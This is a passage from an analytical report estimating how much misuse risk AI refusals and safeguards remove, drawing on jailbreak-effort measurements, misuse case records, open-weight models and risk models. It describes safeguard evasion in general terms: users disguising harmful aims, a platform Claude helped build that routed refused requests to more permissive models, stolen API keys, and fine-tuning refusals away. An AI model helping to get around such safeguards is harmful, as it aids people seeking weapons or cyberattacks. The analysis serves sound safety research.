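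|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer that tried each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But among 100,000 prompts there would be one that gets an answer 1.7% of the time, and a user who found it and sent it 41 times would have about a 50% chance of getting an answer at least once.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been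 off by much more than that.

The forecasts did better than a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts in the sample. That curve underestimated the most effective prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, because it relied on typical prompts to predict extreme ones. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which a computer can calculate without generating any text. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time.

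The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold. The simulated attackers also never learned from a refusal, as real ones do, so for determined attackers such a forecast is probably closer to a lower limit than a best guess. It would still be a large improvement on a refusal rate, because a developer whose model passed every test could use the near misses to tell whether the model was safe by a wide margin or had just been tested on too few prompts.

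Someone who tries thousands of prompts and repeats the most promising ones is testing the model's weakest points, which the average refusal rate barely measures.

### Evasion costs for casual users and determined actors

The evidence suggests that a casual user who wants help with conventional violence could get past safeguards with almost no effort on many chatbots in late 2025, and in less than half a day on the four leading ones in May 2026. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, it still takes little effort on weakly protected models, where publicly known methods work. On the best-protected models, it takes more effort than a casual user would make. If experts need most of a working day and a new idea, someone who gives up after an evening has little chance unless another person shares a working jailbreak.

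The measured time for a skilled, determined actor to find a universal jailbreak on a well-protected model is six or seven hours. Getting past safeguards throughout a project would take longer, because developers repair weaknesses. If an attacker had to find a new jailbreak every month, a six-month project would require about 40 hours of this work. Newer models may also be harder to jailbreak. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did. There is no good measurement for determined novices, but AISI expects that they would take far longer. A range from one day to one month seems reasonable for determined actors as a group, though the upper end is based mostly on judgement.

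The earlier example of a six-month attack shows what such delays would achieve, using the same invented distributions of persistence.

| Delay from safeguards | Cut in successful attackers, exponential persistence | Cut, Pareto persistence |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2% | 1% |
| One week | 11% | 6% |
| One month | 39% | 21% |

These reductions count only the delay, and bans or police reports could stop more people. They also assume that the attacker keeps working on a well-protected model when a weaker one might do. The example of a thousand malicious users assumed that refusals stop determined actors 20% of the time. That now looks like a reasonable guess for a model with good classifiers, but high for refusal training alone.

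## What do blocked users do next, and what do real cases show?

Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get past one model, but a user it refuses can try another, buy access through a reseller, or download a model that no company controls. Criminologists call this displacement. If it is common, one company's refusals may prevent much less harm than they appear to. Records of real misuse give some idea of what models refuse, what they answer, and where people go next.

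### Poisons and biological weapons on ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, and OpenAI said most of the requests were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). A poisoner can usually reach only a few people, far fewer than the millions a contagious pathogen could kill, so most of these users were probably not looking for a way to cause a catastrophe. The requests were made no earlier than the summer of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the people OpenAI noticed were at most about one in a million.

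ChatGPT answered at least some of them. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate". A high-school student could have followed some of the instructions. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers.

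Neither source explains exactly how OpenAI found these users. OpenAI suspended them but did not report them to the authorities, which the law did not require it to do. It told the newspaper that it refers requests to the police when it considers them a credible danger. Neither source mentions a later poisoning or attack.

These reports also don't give the number of people ChatGPT refused, so the share of people it helped could be 5% or 95%. Suspending an account after the model has answered does little to reduce the risk from that answer, because the user can keep a copy.

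### Biologists who worked around Claude's limits

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, but the cases show what skilled and persistent people do when a model refuses.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The blocked request led Anthropic's investigators to a platform through which dozens of life scientists used American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer knew that refusals bothered these customers and had built a fallback to a competitor's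 model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new accounts under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce over-refusal. Claude also helped edit later write-ups of the chikungunya research. Anthropic doesn't say how useful the competitor's answers were. But one developer had automated displacement for everyone on the platform, so a scientist whom Claude refused no longer had to switch models manually.

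The safeguards worked better in the second case. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and far less uplift than a stronger model would have. The researcher still counts towards the assisted share, even though the safeguards removed much of the assistance's value.

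In the other three cases, the classifiers blocked little or nothing. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, for a customer of a reseller. The project aimed to weaken a virus, so the classifiers let it through. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned these two researchers for using Claude from countries it does not serve.

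Anthropic reports no harm from any of the five projects and does not take them as a sign that a biological attack is near. It concludes that users who openly state a harmful aim tend to be unsophisticated, while more capable users can present the same work as medicine or defence. If so, refusals that depend on visible intent will stop the less capable users and let through the more capable ones. A refusal rate is most misleading as a measure of risk removed when capability and getting past refusals are correlated in this way.

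### Hackers, spies and weapons engineers

The harm is much clearer in the hacking cases in the same report, which cover December 2025 to August 2026.

| Who used Claude | What it helped with | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | Every stage, including rebuilding malware after security software detected it | Mail records from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
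| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Finding passwords and keys, breaking in, copying data | Over a terabyte from one technology company; data on about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searching for unknown software flaws and writing attacks that use them | Bulk student data; citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses |
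| One French-speaking activist | Developing a new attack on websites and managing other AI agents | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

Anthropic does not say how many requests Claude refused in these cases, but the amount of work it completed suggests that refusals were a minor obstacle. Anthropic's investigators found and disrupted the operations after much of the damage had occurred. Stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, also made bans harder to apply than usual. The activist worked for a month entirely on keys he or she had stolen from other customers, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks. Blocking a stolen key cuts off its rightful owner as well as the thief, and the thief may have others.

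In a weapons case from Yemen, refusals hindered a project but didn't stop it. A group there used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid what the software was for and got enough answers to continue. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

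One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time. None of the misuse in the report involved the more capable Fable and Mythos models, except for one case in which a company copied Claude's abilities to train its own model. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the models' safeguards work, because Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of the period the report covers, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

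### Who is missing from the records

All these cases involve people whom a developer or journalist noticed. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may deliberately use open models or other companies' models to avoid its monitoring. The law firm concludes that Anthropic's data probably understate what such attackers are doing.

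The case studies also leave out people who gave up after a refusal, because developers have little reason to describe someone who asks one terrible question and never returns. Anthropic says it chose cases that were notable or new rather than typical. The closest it came to a representative sample was a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had worrying potential uses.

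So the records leave out both the greatest successes and the greatest failures of refusal training, and nobody can calculate an assisted share from them. They do show that some users persist for weeks and return within days of a ban. The number of such users matters a great deal, but the records give only a lower limit.

### When a user can try five models

How much one company's refusals reduce misuse depends on how other companies' models behave. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and each model refuses a given user 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a user who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting help from at least one. Each company could still truthfully report that it turns away 90% of such users.

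| Refusal rates of the five models | Chance that at least one helps |
|---|---|
| All at 99% | 5% |
| All at 90% | 41% |
| Four at 90%, one at 50% | 67% |
| Four at 99%, one at 50% | 52% |
| Four at 99%, one at 0% | 100% |

In the fourth row, four companies have a tenth of the failures they had in the third, but the user still has a better than even chance of getting help. The other companies can't reduce the risk below the level set by the least strict of the capable models. If one model never refuses, the strictness of the others affects only how quickly a user finds it.

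Independence is a questionable assumption. Companies train their models on similar data with similar rules, so the models probably tend to refuse the same requests. If all five refused exactly the same people, the user's chance of getting help would stay at 10%. But a user can try each model many times.

Real models also differ in capability, which matters more. Let s be the share of blocked users who switch to another model, and v the value of that model's help as a fraction of what the first model's help would have been worth. If everyone who switches gets that help, refusals prevent only a fraction 1 − s × v of the harm they seem to prevent.

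In the earlier example of 990 casual users and ten determined actors who could each do a thousand times as much harm, refusals removed 27% of the risk. Now suppose that a quarter of the blocked casual users and all of the blocked determined actors switch to a model that is 60% as useful and never refuses. Refusals now remove only 15% of the total risk. If the second model is just as useful as the first, they remove 7%, all of it from casual users who gave up. For determined actors, the value of refusals is therefore roughly the difference in usefulness between the best model that refuses and the best one that doesn't.

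### How far behind open-weight models are

Most models that don't refuse are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. Their developers can't monitor how people use the copies, ban anyone or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Developers can still train these models to refuse, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that users with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Refusals may still discourage people who use an open model as released, but they protect against other users only to the extent that removing them takes effort.

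Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how weak that protection might be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. After they retrained the model, it refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

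The retrained model was still weaker overall than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model a few months earlier. It scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest, although the two scored about the same on average in outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also found that other open models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests, so its release added little new risk.

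The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested on the model's limited capabilities and hardly at all on its refusals. The study's budget also doesn't show what an ordinary user would have to spend to remove the refusals, because most of the effort went into raising the model's capabilities, and people have already published copies of many open models with the refusals removed. As with a shared jailbreak, others can download the result once one person has done the work.

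The reassurance from 2025 is already out of date, at least in cybersecurity. AISI found that the best open model it tested in July 2026, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely interfered with these tests. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals with a few more attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards of a newer open model, Kimi K3, did not block offensive hacking work at all, although the model was much worse than the leading American models at developing attacks on software flaws.

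The gap has since stayed about the same while models on both sides have improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Anthropic has never offered it to the general public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in November, did about as well, and neither model completed the hardest network. For this kind of task, Anthropic's restrictions delayed public access to a comparable model by about five months.

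Other measures give similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which the best open model is GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index of ability and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. None of these measures covers biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

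Closed models may be helping open ones keep up. Anthropic says that several Chinese companies have used networks of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. It counted more than 151 million such exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contained little about dangerous subjects, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over to it. Refusing every harmful request would not prevent this, because most of the requests that transfer the ability are harmless.

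Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* concludes that the guardrails of the big AI companies won't work in the long term, because people will be able to get the same advice from smaller and cheaper open models. The essay argues that this could be worse than it sounds, because people can get the ability to do harm from a model without the years of training it used to require. Many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but murderous doctors are rare, partly because their training also teaches a code of ethics.

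That argument seems right about the long term, if companies keep releasing open models this capable. But a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders with early access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. In biology, a few months would help less, because a vaccine takes longer.

### Cheap models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency linked the falling cost of such attacks to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Underground markets were already selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services in July, according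 to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

Open models and resellers let attackers avoid different safeguards. An attacker who runs an open model faces no classifiers, monitoring or bans, and can remove whatever refusals it has. A reseller's customer usually still reaches the original model, which may refuse as often as before, but the developer sees only the account of the reseller or of someone whose key the reseller stole. Resale therefore weakens bans and identity checks far more than it weakens refusals, unless the reseller also redirects refused requests, as the platform in the chikungunya case did.

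The NCSC's finding is consistent with displacement but does not prove it, because attackers may have chosen open models for their price without ever being refused. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That difference would matter to someone attacking thousands of targets, even if no model refused.

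The NCSC also said that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attackers gain speed, persistence and lower cost. That is still uplift, because someone who can search a hundred networks in the time it used to take to search one will find more vulnerable ones. But this evidence comes from a large number of moderately harmful attacks, so it is a poor guide to how a person planning a single catastrophe would behave.

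### Do blocked offenders move elsewhere?

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Together, the evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement, where crime moves to another place or target, as when a burglar who meets a better lock goes next door. Guerette and Bowers found some displacement in 26% of the checks, and where it occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. In 27% of the checks, crime also fell outside the area or type of target that the measure protected.

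Later reviews broadly agree that stopping crime in one place doesn't usually just move it nearby. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019) examined 65 studies of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets with the most crime, and found that crime on neighbouring streets was more likely to fall than rise. Even people with a strong motive don't always look for another method. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) studied suicides in England and Wales between 1963 and 1975, when natural gas replaced the poisonous coal gas in people's homes. Deaths from domestic gas almost disappeared, and the total number of suicides fell by about a third, even though other methods remained available.

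This is encouraging for refusals because it suggests that many people want to do one particular thing in one convenient way and stop when they can't. But the comparison is too favourable for three reasons. A burglar who switches targets has to learn a new street and run new risks, while a chatbot user only has to open another tab. The reviews mostly looked for crime in nearby places, because changes of method are much harder to detect. And 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it can't be used as an estimate of s in the formula above.

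Studies of aircraft hijacking are more relevant to determined actors. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero analysed 1,101 hijacking attempts made between 1931 and 2003. Metal detectors and police at airport checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall. But when the researchers separated hijackers by motive, security policies had a significant effect only on non-terrorists. Many of the non-terrorists wanted money or a flight to Cuba, and gave up when hijacking became harder.

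Terrorists also changed their methods. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The former Boko Haram members in Juelich's study described working around AI refusals in a similar way.

Most casual users will therefore probably stop after a refusal or after trying one or two other chatbots, while nearly all determined actors will keep looking. The determined ones may still end up with less useful help. The bird flu researcher kept working for weeks after the classifiers ruled out Anthropic's stronger models, but got little more than clerical help. A hacker who couldn't get Mythos 5 in June had to use weaker models until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November.

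## What do risk models and expert forecasts say safeguards remove?

Records of misuse leave out the people who gave up after a refusal and the attackers nobody noticed, so they can't show how much risk safeguards remove. Some researchers instead build risk models that break an attack into steps and estimate each one, while others ask experts to forecast the overall risk. The risk models mostly describe the danger before safeguards, and the main forecast that includes safeguards doesn't separate the effect of refusals from that of other measures.

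### Six factors behind a lone attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models how AI could change the risk from lone attackers who engineer a virus. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, published the work. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, so it leaves out groups like Aum Shinrikyo. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. Expected deaths per year are the product of six factors:

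A × L × O × R × E × D

Here A is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment. L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory with the effort they are willing to put in, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as police detection. R is the share who would seriously try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

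Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money. For all three groups, E is about 20% and D is about 2.5 million. Righetti's estimate of the chance of such an epidemic without help from advanced AI is 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%), or about 2,000 expected deaths a year (146 to 35,000).

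The main AI scenario assumes that, in a controlled trial, a model raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It also assumes that the model helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0% a year (0.15% to 13%) and expected deaths rise to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

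The death figures are medians of many simulations, each with different assumptions. The averages, which are a better measure of expected harm, would be higher because a few simulations give enormous tolls. If the results follow a log-normal curve, the averages would be about four times the medians. That ratio is about the same with and without AI, so using averages would hardly change the share of the risk that safeguards could remove.

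### Who carries the added risk

The table shows what Righetti changes in the AI scenario. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies each group's present chance of an attack by the increases in its two rates.

| Group | People | Could make the virus: today → with AI | Would try, per million a year: today → with AI | Chance of an attack per year, today | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
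| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.35% | 0.7% |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05% | 1.0% |

The chances in the last column add up to nearly eight times today's total, close to the sevenfold rise in the full simulation. About 62% of the increase comes from STEM graduates, 28% from everyone else and 10% from PhDs, although PhDs make up 70% of today's total. Righetti gives two values for the third group's current success rate, 0.1% and 0.05%. Using the lower value, that group's share of the increase would be 44%, and the PhDs' share would still be small.

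Most of the added risk in the model comes from people with little laboratory training, who may also find it harder to get past safeguards, so refusals could help reduce it. But the model has no factor for safeguards, and all its estimates describe the risk before any mitigation. Righetti says that classifiers, filtered training data and restricted access can substantially reduce the risk, but does not estimate by how much. To add safeguards to the model, a developer would have to decide which people they would stop and lower L or O for those people.

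Even between the three groups, it matters who gets past the safeguards. If people without the necessary skills are as likely to try as people with them, about five people a year would make a serious attempt in the AI scenario, and about 1% of them would have PhDs. If all the PhDs got past the safeguards and nobody else did, the model would turn away 99% of malicious users but leave 10% of the added risk. That is still a large reduction, but the remaining risk is ten times the 1% you would expect from the refusal rate.

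Differences within each group could matter more. Even with AI, 89% of the STEM graduates who tried would fail in the laboratory. If success depends mainly on skill and patience, about 3% of all malicious users account for all of the added risk. If those same people can get past refusals, an AI model could turn away the other 97% without removing any of that risk. If success is mainly luck, everyone in a group poses about the same expected harm and this problem disappears. Success presumably depends on both, but the risk model's group averages can't show how much each matters.

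### How long attackers keep trying

Righetti also estimates persistence, for which the earlier examples used invented figures. Among people who put in at least one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. This is roughly a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 (90% range 0.5 to 1.55).

These would-be attackers are more patient than those in the earlier example, which used an index of 1.5. If safeguards added two months to a six-month project, they would stop 25% of the people who would otherwise have finished, instead of 35%. Across the range for the index, they would stop between 13% and 36%.

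The evidence for this curve is thin. It includes 13 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons, 14 other lone-attacker plots, and an expert survey, with data on diets and online courses as a check. Arrests ended many of the plots, so some of the plotters might have persisted longer. But people who gave up after a few weeks would rarely appear in any record.

People who persist for longer are more likely to succeed. In the survey that Righetti uses, the median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of making the virus without advanced AI was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. People who would work for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes, after adjusting for the share of people who last that long.

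Righetti gives a simple example of how AI could shift success towards less patient people. Ten people are willing to spend a month on a weapon, but only two of them would spend three months. A month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. On average, 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8 people succeed. If AI lets people fit three attempts into one month, all ten have a 50% chance and five succeed on average.

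All 3.2 additional successes come from the eight people who would have given up after a month. The two patient people already had a 50% chance. Refusals that stopped just those eight would therefore remove the entire uplift, with a refusal rate of only 80%. A model based on averages would underestimate the effect of refusals in this case.

### A forecast that includes safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, on the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus, and was 0.4% if a package of safeguards was also in place. By these estimates, the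 safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 89%.

The 0.4% forecast assumes two sets of safeguards, so the 89% doesn't measure the effect of refusals alone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, developers of leading models had to keep the weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks. Major economies also had to require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and screen orders for anything suspicious.

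The same total reduction could be split between the two parts in many ways. If they worked independently and equally well, each alone would remove about two thirds of the added risk. If screening alone removed 80%, the measures for AI models would have to remove only about half of the remainder. Even a separate figure for those measures would not isolate the effect of refusal training, since they also include closed weights and whatever other defences against jailbreaks the experts had in mind.

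The package also prevents the easiest form of displacement, because in the survey's scenario a blocked user can't download a leading open-weight model. In reality, open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. DNA screening would still work against someone who had switched models, because it doesn't depend on where the person got the instructions. Refusals alone should therefore do worse than the package, because they cover fewer models and act at only one step of the attack.

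The 89% is also less precise than it looks. If the median with safeguards had been 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the reduction would have been 79%. The figure is calculated from the medians of three separate answers, so the typical expert did not necessarily expect a reduction of that size. Human-caused epidemics can start with laboratory accidents, so part of the 0.3% baseline is risk that no AI safeguard could remove.

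### What a laboratory trial changed

The forecasters had to guess how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in mid-2025 with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted three tasks needed to reconstruct a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use several AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

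About four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign of uplift, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. This suggests that mid-2025 models could offer little help of this kind for refusals to block. Models have improved greatly since then, so refusals may now block more help.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts of these results from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

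Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, which had contradicted most people's expectations about AI. Their median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues defined this as an outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

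Parry and colleagues asked what the forecasters would think if a later trial found higher success rates among novices with AI. Results that showed a large effect would change the forecast more.

| Novices with AI who complete the tasks | Median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In these forecasts, risk rises almost linearly, by a little over 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of novices who succeed. On that reasoning, safeguards that cut novices' success rate from 50% to 25% would remove 60% of the added risk. But the same reduction could come from stopping careless people who would never have carried out an attack or from stopping the few who would, and the success rate among trial volunteers doesn't show which.

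### More attackers or more attacks

In cybersecurity, serious attacks happen every day, so a model can start from actual incidents. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, built the nine cyber risk models mentioned earlier using the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and attack method, and multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

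Experts estimate a most likely value and a range for how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark. A simulation then combines these estimates. None of the four factors represents safeguards, so the results describe what a model of a given ability could do for attackers who can use it freely. A developer would have to adjust the inputs to account for refusals.

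Splitting the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes helps with that adjustment. AI could increase attacks by bringing in beginners or by letting existing gangs attack more often. Refusals might discourage many of the beginners but only slow down the gangs.

But multiplying the two averages can give a very wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose 100 attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, an average of ten each. Ninety of them are beginners who make one attempt each, and the other ten make 91 each. If refusals stop all the beginners, 910 attempts remain, a reduction of 9%. A risk model that lowers the number of attackers to ten without changing the average would predict only 100 remaining attempts, leading the developer to think refusals had prevented 90%.

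SaferAI's models partly avoid this by putting hobbyists, criminals and states in separate scenarios. Within each scenario, though, the factors are independent, so attackers who try more often are no more likely to succeed and do no more damage per success. If experience increases attempts, success rates and damage per success in practice, the models understate how much of the harm comes from a few attackers.

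*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers a rarer kind of attack. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, as NotPetya did. The paper's model splits the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. The main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software that gives them control without any action by the victim.

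If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to exploit such flaws, worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional damage a year. In a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if this capability was widely available. GovAI reports that the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. This work supports testing models for the capability, but it gives no estimate of how much risk refusals would remove.

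### What averages leave out

The table compares how these studies treat safeguards, severity and the link between them.

| Study | Safeguards | Severity | Can more harmful people be better at getting past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | No factor for them | Deaths per epidemic, the same for all groups | No: skill differs by group, but nobody has to get past anything |
| Williams and colleagues | One combined package | More than 100,000 deaths | Only if a forecaster thinks of it |
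| Parry and colleagues | None in the trial scenarios | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | Only if a forecaster thinks of it |
| Murray and colleagues | No factor for them | Dollars per successful attack | No: averages within each scenario |
| Halstead and Righetti | No separate factor | Dollars per year, and the chance of a $10 billion worm | No: capability and willingness only |

None of the models includes the covariance between how much harm a person would cause and whether they get help from the AI. This covariance determines how far the share of risk that remains differs from the share of people who still get help. The uplift model in AISI's safety case comes closest because it includes the time needed to get past safeguards, but it uses a single average for damage.

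To illustrate how large the error might be using Righetti's groups, suppose refusals stop 95% of malicious users without a biology PhD and 20% of those with one (both percentages are invented). PhDs are only about 1% of the people who would try, so refusals stop 94% of all malicious users in every row below.

| Harm per PhD's attack, compared with other attacks | PhDs' share of the added harm | Added harm removed |
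|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 87% |
| 10 times as much | 53% | 55% |
| 100 times as much | 92% | 26% |

Righetti uses the assumption in the first row. But one of the 11 experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model expected biology PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. The median expert and the median superforecaster also thought the chance of a release becoming an epidemic depended on the attacker's training. If these reviewers are right, the added risk is more concentrated among experts, and refusals that mainly stop novices remove much less of it, than the model implies.

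Averages therefore overstate how much risk safeguards remove if the people who could do the most harm are also the best at getting past them. They understate it if AI mainly helps people who give up easily, as in the example of the ten people. For biological weapons, averages seem more likely to overstate it. Righetti's model excludes organised groups, which refusals hinder less, and it gives experts and novices the same expected death toll.

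Wide ranges don't correct for this. In each simulation, Righetti draws one laboratory success rate for all biology PhDs, perhaps 10% in one run and 40% in the next. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the average is, not how much individual PhDs differ. A developer could include every plausible average and still miss that a few people pose most of the risk.

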